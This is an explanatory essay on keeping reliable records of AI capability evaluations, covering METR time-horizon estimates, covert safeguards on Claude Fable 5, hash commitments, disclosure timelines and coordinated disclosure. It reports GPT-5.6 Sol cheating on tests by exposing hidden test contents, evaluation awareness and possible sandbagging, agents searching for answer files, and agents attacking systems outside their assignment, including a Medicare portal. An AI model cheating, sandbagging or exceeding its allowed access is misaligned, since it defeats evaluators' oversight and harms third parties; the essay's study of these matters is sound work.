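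Other choices in the analysis matter about as much as the mistake did. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which also flattens the curve. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, so a strictly better performance would have produced a lower score. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowered the horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate, so the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

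METR's published figures also contain smaller discrepancies. Its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, while its January table lists 173 minutes (2 hours 53 minutes) for the same model on the old suite. According to METR's March post, it typically makes eight attempts per task, but its public methods page gives the number as six. These differences don't change anyone's view of the models, but someone trying to reproduce a figure two years later would want to know which number applied to which run.

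METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders have been able to check its results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-fitted the results for 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times, which METR had measured for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated for the rest. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the models' horizons by 28–47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. These checks, which would have been impossible with only METR's headline numbers, show that the trend is much more robust than any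 single model's figure.

METR changed the suite again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. A record of a test like that should name the judges, give their criteria, and state whether they knew which work came from a model. Without those details, nobody can repeat the scoring, even with every transcript.

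### Three answers to one question about cheating

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026, the scoring rule mattered more than anything in the curve fitting. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the secret tests contained. In another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. METR (2026) had not detected so much cheating in any other public model it had run in its standard scaffold, and it calculated the horizon in three ways:

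| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work because excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the first figure to Opus 4.6 and equates the last with nearly seven working weeks.

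METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That may well be right, but the conclusion rests on evidence other than the test. A record should report test results separately from judgments about the model, and make clear what evidence each judgment rests on.

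METR's usual rule is a sensible default for measuring whether a model can do the task as set. But when an evaluator is looking for latent capabilities, a cheating run is also a finding, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown some hacking skill. The evaluator should count the run as a failure at the task, keep the transcript, and describe what the model did. METR also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, which is another reason to store the exact text.

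The sample record follows the same approach at a smaller scale. Its result is 30 of 120 if the four cheating runs count as failures, 30 of 116 if the testers leave them out, and 34 of 120 if they count as successes. This choice changes the score by about 3 points, so one line is enough to report it. If the choice changes the conclusion, all three results belong in the summary.

### Claude Fable 5 and its hidden limits

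An outside evaluator can follow every good practice and still describe the wrong thing if the developer covertly weakens the model's answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards in several fields. When a user asked about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, a less powerful model answered instead, and the user saw a notice of the switch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Fable 5 still answered requests about developing leading AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, but Anthropic weakened those answers with no sign to the user.

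Anthropic had disclosed this itself, in a paragraph of a 319-page system card. The paragraph described "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user" and affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic argued that enforcing the restriction through safeguards avoided helping the people most willing to break its terms.

Readers found the paragraph within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to losing access to leading models for his work "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging everyone else's, which would increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy supported the claim that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead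 Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, pointed out that medical research depends on AI work too. Lambert objected to the secrecy, but Howard's and Neyshabur's points would also apply to an open refusal.

By the next day Anthropic had decided to make these safeguards visible. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The restriction itself stayed, so the change addressed Lambert's complaint much better than Howard's.

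The secrecy was the main problem for evaluators. Suppose someone had tested Fable 5 on 200 AI development tasks on the afternoon of 9 June. The 0.03% figure is an average over all traffic, and the safeguard targeted exactly this kind of request, so it could have affected all 200. The evaluator would have recorded weak answers, no refusals and no notices, and concluded that the model was mediocre at AI research. That would have been accurate about the service customers got that day, but it might have been badly wrong about what the weights could do. If someone later got much better work from the same weights, they would seem to have discovered a latent capability, although Anthropic had deliberately suppressed it.

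The safeguards field should therefore have separate entries for what the evaluator observed, such as "no refusals seen", and what the developer has confirmed, such as "no hidden interventions on this account". Only the developer can make the second kind of statement, and it is worth asking for in writing. Some testers also get a version without safeguards, as METR did when OpenAI gave it both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without guardrails, which METR calls "railfree". Running both on the same tasks would show how much the safeguards reduce performance.

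Evaluators without that access can look for uneven results. If a model does well at ordinary programming but unexpectedly badly at programming for AI training, it may have a hidden limit, or the second kind of task may just be harder. Evaluators should also save a copy of the system card as it stood on the day of the test and read it, all 319 pages if necessary. The same caution applies to developer-supplied scaffolds. Goldman recalls that developers had complained earlier in the year about unannounced changes to Anthropic's Claude Code tool that they thought made it worse.

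### Signs that the model recognised the test

A developer's safeguards can differ between a test and real use, and so can the model's behaviour if it can tell which is which. Anthropic considered this possibility in its 2026 risk report, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* dates to August. According to Kumari's summary in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic found that its models had in some scenarios recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and it thinks they may do so more consistently than researchers believe. It also concedes that its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

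The main worry with latent capabilities is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A sandbagged test looks exactly like one that found no capability. Anthropic describes models sandbagging on human instructions or by their own choice, for example to improve their chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

The evidence from OpenAI is less direct. When its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they were working on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing benchmark by Wang and colleagues. OpenAI reported that the models became intensely focused on solving the evaluation and tried to reach its solutions. It also found searches for hidden files and evaluation code in a training run that contributed to the model involved. Kumari presents this behaviour as similar to what Anthropic found, but notes that OpenAI did not explicitly conclude that the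 models knew they were being tested. Looking for an answer file does not show whether a model thinks it is being watched, and it is plainly not an attempt to score badly.

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, and METR reported observing "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the test environment. METR did not claim that Sol had held back, but it warned that it might worry more if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. For the same reason, an absence of remarks about testing is only weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed it is being tested.

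A useful entry in the record first states whether the evaluator read the final answers, summaries of the reasoning or the raw reasoning, because these reveal very different amounts. It then gives the number of runs in which the model mentioned a test, quotes a few examples, and compares the scores of those runs with the rest. In the sample record, the model succeeded in 2 of the 9 runs that mentioned a test (22%) and 28 of the other 111 (25%). This shows no sign that the model held back, but nine runs are too few to rule it out. Where possible, the comparison should be between runs at the same task, because a model may mention tests more often when a task is hard or looks artificial.

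Anthropic has responded by making its evaluations more realistic, with scenarios based on real internal transcripts, and by keeping lines of evidence that don't depend on realism, such as monitoring after release. The second approach seems more reliable over time, because evaluations have to become more realistic as models get better at spotting artificial settings, while monitoring already covers real use. However, monitoring can reveal a capability only after somebody has used it.

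### Recording who could edit the record

The published account of a sound test can still be incomplete if the developer had a say in what was published. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR explains in a footnote that it understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

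By November METR had negotiated better terms with Anthropic for a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a redaction summary. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, quoted Anthropic's reason (confidential information that could help competitors), and listed in a table which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

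Readers still can't check the main finding, which 80,000 Hours reports as progress about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). But they can see how much they are taking on trust, and a later investigator with access would know what to ask for. Any evaluator who signs a nondisclosure agreement should try to get at least those two disclosure rights, and can use the same format.

### System cards as dated records

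A system card is usually the only public record of what the developer had tested by the day of release, so if it is late or missing, nobody else can supply that information. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's term for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said it considered the first version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying that it was not a frontier model.

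Both explanations rest on how the developer labeled the release, which doesn't limit what users can find. Someone who discovered a new capability in Gemini 2.5 Pro during those three weeks could not have told whether Google had already measured it. GPT-4.1 had no card to compare against. It is reasonable to argue that a model weaker than its predecessors doesn't need a card because it adds little risk, but a one-page record with the snapshot and a few scores would have taken very little work.

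Developers also handle revisions in different ways. OpenAI has often issued an addendum when it releases a variant, as it did for GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, which leaves the original card unchanged. Google's model cards carry a "last updated" date, but readers need an earlier copy to see what changed. Anthropic now publishes risk reports as well as system cards, so its assessment of a model can change after release while the system card stays the same.

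Fable 5 shows why a card's version matters even when the card is thorough and released with the model. Its card included a paragraph about invisible limits, a policy that Anthropic dropped within a day. A researcher who cites that paragraph without giving the date will misdescribe the product that most people used. Someone who reads only about the later policy may wrongly assume that a test from 9 June ran under visible safeguards.

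METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a better model for revisions than any of these. It has a dated log with an entry for each model added, and in the entry for 3 March 2026 METR admits the mistake in the curve fitting. The entry for 8 May adds "Claude Mythos Preview (early)", which shows that METR did not test the final snapshot. It also introduces a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The January post with the old figures is still online, so anyone can compare them with the corrected ones. A developer could do the same with its system cards by keeping every version at its own address, with a list of what changed and when.

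METR also lists recent models that it has not measured. In an August 2026 copy, these included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Without this list, a later reader could mistake a missing score for a test that found nothing. METR also warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

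## Proving a date and reconstructing what was known when

The reliability of the dates in an evaluation record depends on the people who entered them. If the testers of the invented model Heron-2 publish on 15 September and write that they finished on 4 September, a sceptic can reasonably ask for proof. Publishing on 4 September would have provided it, but some records can't be published immediately, such as one explaining how to attack software that nobody has fixed. A hash commitment lets the testers establish the date now and publish the record later.

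### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short code. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code. To commit to their record, the Heron-2 testers would:

1. save the final record as a file and stop editing it
2. generate a long random value, say 32 bytes, and join it to the file
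3. compute the hash of the combined file
4. publish the hash where other people will date and copy it, and keep the file and the random value secret
5. later publish both, so that anyone can compute the hash again and compare

In short, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two files end to end:

commitment = H(random value ‖ document)

The random value protects documents that somebody could guess. Suppose the testers committed only to the sentence "Heron-2 repaired N of 120 programs". N has 121 possible values, so a rival could hash all 121 sentences in less than a second and see which one matched the commitment. Nora Foundation's *Cryptographic Hashing* gives the same warning about phone numbers and dates. With 32 random bytes added, the rival would have to try up to 2^256 values for each sentence.

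If the hashes match in step 5, the document existed, unaltered, by the day the testers published the hash. The match doesn't show who wrote the document, whether it is true or complete, or whether it is the only one. The testers could commit to one record in which Heron-2 succeeds and another in which it fails, then open whichever turns out to be right. For ten yes-or-no predictions, 1,024 documents cover every possible outcome, so one of them will get all ten right. Readers therefore need to know how many commitments the testers made and whether they have promised to open all of them.

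A commitment also shows only that the document existed by a certain date. If the testers need to show they wrote it after a particular day, they can include something nobody could have predicted, such as that day's closing share prices.

### Who vouches for the date

A hash on the testers' own website is weak evidence, because they can edit the page. Somebody else has to vouch for the date, and there are three common arrangements:

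| Method | How it works | Whom readers have to trust | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted timestamp | An outside authority adds the time to the hash and signs both | The authority's clock and signing key | Somebody steals the key, or the authority backdates |
| Public append-only log | The operator adds the hash to a list from which nobody should remove anything | The operator, unless outsiders keep copies | The operator shows different lists to different people |
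| Deposit | A notary, lawyer or public body stores the whole document | The depositary | The document leaks or gets lost |

Trusted timestamps usually follow the RFC 3161 standard. Getting one takes seconds, and the timestamping authority never sees the document. MCP Tool Shop, whose record-keeping software offers these timestamps as an option, notes that chaining records by their hashes makes tampering detectable but doesn't prevent it.

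Large logs often hash their entries' hashes together in pairs, repeating until a single root hash is left. Proving that one entry is among a million then takes only about 20 other hashes (log₂ 1,000,000), and anyone who saved the root can detect a later change. Some operators put the root in Bitcoin's public ledger. CW&T, which does this for a registry of cards, says this shows only that a registration existed by a certain time, not who made it. A log also needs a reliable clock, and the detailed log design in *Verifiable Telemetry Ledgers* (El Khatabi, 2026) still requires an external timestamp.

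Deposit is the only one of the three methods that lets an outsider read the document before its release and confirm that it names a model and describes a real result, but it also means that one more organisation holds a possibly dangerous file. For most evaluations, timestamps from two authorities plus a public post are probably enough. Deposit makes more sense when the file has to stay secret for years.

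### Anthropic's 15 commitments

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, almost all the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues therefore published hashes of 15 reports and exploits. Six were about ways for an ordinary user to take control of a computer, three were about cryptography libraries and two were about browser attacks. The other four were about a phone's lock screen, a remote crash, a flaw in Linux's logic and a flaw in software that runs virtual machines.

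Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to its document once disclosure was complete, and no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the flaw. They acknowledged that the method has limits, since the files "could be empty".

Anthropic used SHA-3-224 and wrote that the scheme relies on the difficulty of working back from a hash to its document. That difficulty keeps the reports secret. Preventing Anthropic from swapping in another document depends instead on the difficulty of finding two files with the same hash, because Anthropic chose the original and could have prepared such a pair in advance. Finding a pair would take about 2^112 attempts, so in practice the commitments are also safe against substitution.

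The deadlines are harder to check than the hashes because the 135 days run from each report, and the post gives no report dates. A flaw reported on 7 April was due for disclosure by 20 August. On 17 July, the post still showed all 15 hashes unopened, so there were no documents to compare with them. This was not necessarily a breach, because only flaws reported before 4 March would have been overdue, and Carlini and colleagues described their findings as the work of about a month.

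Anthropic has published many findings elsewhere, on *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026), and some of them look like the flaws behind the April hashes:

| April commitment | Possible counterpart | Flaw or fix public | 135 days over by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography report | Certificate bypass in the Botan library | 7 April | 20 August |
| Virtual machine exploit | Memory flaw in Amazon's Firecracker | 7 April | 20 August |
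| FreeBSD report and exploit | Memory flaw in terminal code | 21 April | 3 September |
| A Linux report and exploit | Memory flaw in "futex" code | 11 April | 5 August |

The Linux deadline is based on 23 March, the date Anthropic says it reported the flaw. The other three deadlines are based on the assumption that Anthropic reported each flaw no later than the day it became public.

None of these matches is certain. Carlini and colleagues wrote that one cryptography flaw, a bypass of certificate checks, had become public that morning, and OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026) dates the Botan flaw to 7 April. But they called their flaw critical, while the dashboard rates Botan's as high and lists a critical certificate flaw in another library, wolfSSL. NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) shows that the US vulnerability database received the Firecracker record on 7 April, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division,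 thanked Anthropic for reporting the flaw. But the April post described its virtual machine flaw as unpatched. Anthropic may have written that passage before the fix came out, or the hash may belong to a different flaw.

Even a correct match would not provide the file behind an April hash. The dashboard uses SHA-3-512 and a different document format. The document for the Linux flaw contains a timestamp of 14 May, so it can't be a file that Anthropic hashed by 7 April. It includes the text of an email to the Linux maintainers, which may resemble the April report, but even one different line break would change the hash. Only the original files can show whether Anthropic had what it claimed, so the dashboard can't settle whether Anthropic kept its promise after 17 July.

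Opening the files might still not settle what the model can do. The FreeBSD Project's *Kernel use-after-free bug in the TIOCNOTTY handler* (2026) credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", but a forum thread, *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, points out that this doesn't reveal whether he used Mythos Preview or a public model. A commitment can prove that Anthropic had an exploit by 7 April. To support a claim about what a model can do, the sealed file must also identify the model snapshot and any human help, as any other evaluation record must.

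### A commitment dated before its document

The dashboard has a ledger with 7,349 entries as of 2 November, each with a hash and a "date committed". In May, Anthropic wrote that with the ledger, a finding's "existence and commitment date can be proved". The Linux entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1BCAFJCC · torvalds/linux*, is a useful test of that claim because Anthropic has now published the document behind it. The dates are:

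- **23 March:** Anthropic sends the report, and a maintainer acknowledges it.
- **24 March, 14:10 Pacific time:** Anthropic commits to the finding, according to the ledger.
- **11 April:** The patch comes out.
- **14 May:** This is the creation time inside the document.
- **17 August:** Anthropic reveals the finding.

A document created on 14 May can't have had a hash on 24 March. The document gives a discovery time of 21:10 UTC on 24 March, which is 14:10 in California, so the "date committed" is probably a copy of the discovery time. Anthropic had reported the flaw the day before, so that time can't be when Anthropic found it and is more likely when somebody logged it.

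This looks more like careless labelling than backdating. Anthropic now warns on the dashboard that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the hash, but anyone who relied on the May wording would have dated the sealed document 51 days too early.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that readers can check an entry by downloading the document and confirming that its SHA-3-512 hash matches the ledger. It specifies the field order, spacing and text encoding, because programs that save the same data differently will get different hashes. A match shows that the hash belongs to the document, but it doesn't prove the March date.

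Independent copies are better evidence of a date because Anthropic can't edit them. For example, a message on a security mailing list run by Openwall (2026) quotes the dashboard's 22 May totals of 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 projects. For the Linux flaw, the best evidence is the public patch of 11 April. A July message on Openwall also mentions that the flaw had received a little publicity in April. The hash adds almost no further evidence, because the flaw was already public when Anthropic created the document.

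Anthropic disclosed this finding 147 days after reporting it. If it is one of the April flaws, that was 12 days past the limit Anthropic had set. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, written about three weeks after the ledger's launch, Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted ten findings that Anthropic had still not disclosed after 90 days. Garrity also found that the disclosure policy contained several deadlines and broad exceptions, which make it hard to establish that a disclosure was late.

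Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* now sets a target of 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 for others, but only for reports from 1 January 2027. Someone who applied the new target to the Linux flaw would wrongly call it 117 days late. Judging a promise fairly requires a saved copy of the wording in force at the time.

Time zones can also cause small errors. Anthropic changed the dashboard from Pacific time to UTC after August, so the evening of 17 August in California became 18 August.

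### Building a timeline

People who ask when a developer "knew" about a capability are often asking about several different events. A good timeline has a separate row for each:

| Event | Good evidence | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed | Hash of the weights, or a dated snapshot name | Using the release date |
| First shown by anyone | Dated transcript or public demonstration | Using the first famous demonstration |
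| First seen by the developer | Test result that a member of staff opened | Counting logs that nobody had read |
| Recognised as important | Memo, escalation or new precaution | Assuming that whoever saw it understood it |
| Told to authorities | Letter and acknowledgement | Counting a press statement |
| Published | Copy held by an outsider | Trusting the date on the page |
| Mitigated | Patch or safeguard in operation | Using the date of the announcement |

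The events can happen in a different order, as when a user discovered before OpenAI did that GPT-3 could make websites.

Many of the dates will be ranges. A company's announcement of a discovery gives the latest possible date for it, but the discovery may have come weeks earlier. An investigator should record the earliest and latest possible dates for each row, with the evidence for both, and leave the row blank if there is no evidence, because guessing a single date hides how much the guess matters.

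The timeline should also record what each party's testing had found at each point. There are three possibilities:

- **Not tested:** Nobody in that group had looked for the capability with this snapshot.
- **Tested with a null result:** Somebody looked and did not find it, using a stated method and budget.
- **Tested and found:** At least one run showed it.

"We had no evidence that the model could do this" is true in both of the first two cases, but the two cases reflect very differently on the developer. If Heron-2's developer never tried the model on faulty programs, the developer had no information about the skill. If the developer ran the model 30 times on one program and it failed every time, the developer could calculate an upper limit for its success rate on that program. Thirty runs may not have been enough, but the developer had at least tested for the skill.

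### GPT-6 Astra's cyber capability

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an unusually full public chronology for a dangerous capability, with four main dates in 2026:

| Date | Public event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it "cannot rule out" that Astra reaches Critical, its cyber level above High | OpenAI had recognised the possibility by this date |
| 1 September | OpenAI classifies Astra as Critical | OpenAI had reached a conclusion by this date |
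| 3 September | Rollout begins with a limited set of customers | Some outsiders could start to use the model |
| 28 September | AISI's results become public | The public had a government body's evidence |

The August statement doesn't fit neatly into any of the three testing states. OpenAI had neither confirmed the capability nor excluded it, so the entry should quote the words "cannot rule out". Shortening this to "OpenAI knew in early August that Astra was Critical" would turn a suspicion into a conclusion. OpenAI announced its conclusion on 1 September, but its staff may have reached it earlier, so it would also be a mistake to assume that OpenAI found out that day.

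None of these dates shows when OpenAI fixed the weights it released, which also leaves a gap in the first row of the timeline. If training continued after 7 August, the model OpenAI was worried about then and the one it classified in September were different snapshots. A capability OpenAI could not rule out in one might have appeared only in the other.

AISI's results are also easy to misdate. TNW reported that AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, all in simulation, the model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (one that reaches a target through software it depends on) against systems outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

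AISI tested a pre-release version, so those weights existed before 3 September. The public learned of the results 25 days after the rollout began, but the publication date doesn't show when AISI ran the tests or told OpenAI about them.

The results concern both what Astra could do and what it did without being asked. They support OpenAI's view that the model had serious cyber skills, but they don't show that OpenAI knew in August about unrequested attacks. That behavior needs a separate timeline, including the date OpenAI first saw it.

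OpenAI limited access at the start, and the version it released to the public refuses advanced cyber requests. The safeguards therefore date from 3 September, but later tests would be needed to show whether they work. Going by the public dates alone, OpenAI warned of the possible capability 27 days before the rollout. This gave customers and governments some time to prepare, though they didn't yet have the detailed evidence.

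### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

A second chronology involving OpenAI has a much longer gap. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The 84 days consist of two delays with different causes. OpenAI learned of the access sometime in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened, and the government heard 10 to 40 days after that. The first delay raises questions about monitoring, since a company can't report something it hasn't noticed. The second raises questions about decisions, because by then OpenAI could have told the government.

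A more exact August date would make the delay much easier to judge. If OpenAI found out on 31 August and needed ten days to confirm what had happened, the delay might be defensible. If it found out on 1 August, a 40-day delay is hard to justify unless OpenAI spent most of that time unsure which system its agent had reached. An investigator would want to know what the first alert was, who first read it, and when that person told a manager.

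US Representative Greg Casar requested similar information from another developer, Anthropic, in a letter about its own security incidents. He asked for the rules on when staff must escalate an incident to leadership and report it to those affected and the government. He also asked what Anthropic still did not know about each incident. That question is useful for any timeline, because companies tend to leave unknown dates out of their accounts.

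The Astra and Medicare chronologies are not a fair test of whether OpenAI generally reports things quickly. Astra was a planned launch, so OpenAI controlled the timing and had staff assigned to the assessment. The Medicare access was an incident that OpenAI first had to detect. But notification mattered more in the Medicare case, because the affected government could not start its own checks until somebody told it. The legal weight of OpenAI's knowledge in August is a separate question.

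### Hindsight and selective records

People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. This hindsight bias affects timelines mostly in the "recognised as important" row. An odd test result from March looks like an obvious warning once somebody has used the same capability in an attack in July.

By late May, Anthropic's models had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had reported 1,596 to maintainers. Suppose criminals had used one of the unreported flaws in June. An investigator could truthfully write that the flaw was on Anthropic's list in May, and many readers would conclude that Anthropic knew about it and did nothing. But some candidates were false alarms, and perhaps nobody had read that entry. If so, it would be more accurate to write that Anthropic held an unreviewed candidate in May. It is reasonable to ask whether Anthropic should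 have reviewed its candidates faster, but the answer should depend on its staffing and priorities, not on which candidate the criminals used.

One way to reduce hindsight bias is to give reviewers only the documents that existed on a chosen date, without telling them the outcome. The reviewers should also see similar warnings that came to nothing. If a developer logged 200 unusual results in a year and three turned out to be serious, a reviewer who reads only those three will see three missed warnings, and would have to read all 200 to judge whether anything set the three apart at the time.

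This only works if the other 197 records survive. Developers have obvious reasons to keep and publish the records that make them look careful, and a hash commitment doesn't cover records they never committed to. Anthropic sensibly never removes a hash from its ledger, and if it withdraws a finding, it marks the entry instead of deleting it. When the November update showed lower totals than October's, Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. But the ledger lists findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, not how often the models searched a program and found nothing, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

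Random selection can help where a developer has committed to all its evaluation records but can't publish them all. NoCherry, a small project, describes a system in which public randomness, drawn after the commitments are made, decides which records the developer must reveal. Suppose a developer commits to 100 records and hopes to hide 10 embarrassing ones. If the draw picks 20, the chance that it misses all 10 is about 9.5%.

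The developer can still cheat by never committing to the embarrassing records. To prevent that, it has to commit to each test plan before running the test, when nobody knows the result, and then account for every plan. An investigator who found a plan with no result would at least know which test to ask about.

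## Reporting a capability found after release

People who find a capability and establish the date of their record still have to decide whom to tell, how much to tell them, and how long to keep it secret from everyone else. Software security has a long-standing custom for this called coordinated disclosure, in which people who find a flaw tell whoever maintains the program, wait an agreed time for a fix, and then publish. Anthropic followed this custom in April when it promised to open its sealed reports within 135 days of reporting each flaw.

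Capabilities fit the custom less well because there is often nothing to patch. A developer can add a safeguard or withdraw a hosted model. But if a model has become good at attacking hospital networks, hospitals also need to strengthen their defenses, and other developers' models may already have the same skill.

### Whom to tell, how much and when

It makes sense to start with whoever can reduce the harm fastest, which depends on the finding:

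| Finding | Tell first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A way around a hosted model's safeguards | The developer | It can change the safeguards within days |
| A dangerous skill in a hosted model | The developer and a government evaluator together | The developer can limit access, but rival models may have the skill too |
| A dangerous skill in an open-weight model | Those who defend the likely targets | The developer can't withdraw the weights |
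| Specific flaws that a model found in software | The maintainers of that software | They have to release the fix |

If the finding is an attack on somebody's design, the designers should also be told early. For example, Anthropic gave HAWK's designers advance notice of its attack.

Delay is most valuable when the finding is a short recipe that works on models people already have. Anyone who read the sentence "Let's think step by step", for example, could use it on GPT-3 the same day. If the skill had been dangerous, publishing that sentence would have given it to every user at once. Delay is much less valuable for a finding like Anthropic's AES attack, because similar work takes a very strong model and a large budget. But even a bare announcement reveals that the problem can be solved, and the first AES runs stopped because the model treated it as hopeless.

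Secrecy also has drawbacks, because defenders can't prepare for attacks they haven't heard of and outsiders can't catch a mistaken claim. A reader of Fort's published tests prompted him to try repaired code, which exposed the false alarms. If Fort had sent his results only to a government office, officials might have gone on believing that those models could tell flawed code from sound code.

Finders can publish the claim early and the method later, which gives much of the benefit of both disclosing and withholding. The developer needs the whole evaluation record, including prompts and transcripts, to reproduce the result, as does a government evaluator who intends to repeat the test. A bank needs to know which attacks to expect and roughly what they cost, but it doesn't need the prompt. The public version can give the model snapshot, the result and the budget, plus a hash commitment to the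 full record.

There is no standard waiting time before disclosing a capability. The delay should probably depend on a specific step defenders are taking, such as installing a patch or testing rival models, and it should end early if someone else publishes the finding or starts misusing the capability. An open-ended delay can easily become permanent, because the developer often has commercial reasons to stay silent. Any statutory deadline takes precedence over these considerations.

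### The 2024 proposal for a clearing house

O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted the software custom to AI after interviewing 66 experts. By dual-use capabilities they mean skills that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, though some of these skills also help defenders. They propose three roles:

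- **Finders** notice the capability. They can be the developer's own staff, hired evaluators, government testers or independent researchers.
- **A coordinator**, ideally a government office, collects the reports, sorts them by urgency and passes on the important ones. This is the clearing house.
- **Defenders** act on the reports. They include the agency responsible for the type of risk, AI developers, and others such as cloud companies and firms that make DNA to order.

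A finder reports the capability to both the developer and the coordinator. The coordinator assigns a serious report to the responsible agency, which checks the evidence and works out a response with the developer. This happens before the public hears of the capability, to give defenders as much time as possible.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model whose developer discovers, partway through training, that it is very good at attacking critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA verifies the evaluation and informs the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find and fix flaws in the infrastructure. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

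This example is an easy one because the developer found the capability itself, the public had no access to the model, and nobody disputed the result. An outsider who finds a capability after release may have none of these advantages.

O'Brien and colleagues also explain that secrecy can give defenders a head start only if malicious actors either don't know about the capability or can't access a model that has it.

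*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a shorter version of the proposal, recommends that the coordinator be an office in the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls. The office would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. At 1,000 reports, each member of staff would have about three and a half working days per report. That is enough time to sort reports but seldom enough to verify them, since checking a single finding can take weeks, as it did with the AES attack. The agencies that receive the reports would therefore have to do most of the checking, and they would need their own evaluators.

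Incidents are easier to define than capabilities, but Kraprayoon and colleagues point out that an incident report arrives after something has gone wrong, while a capability report might prevent it. That is a good reason to collect both. But a capability report needs a threshold, and many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while others might report too little because they doubt that legal protections cover them.

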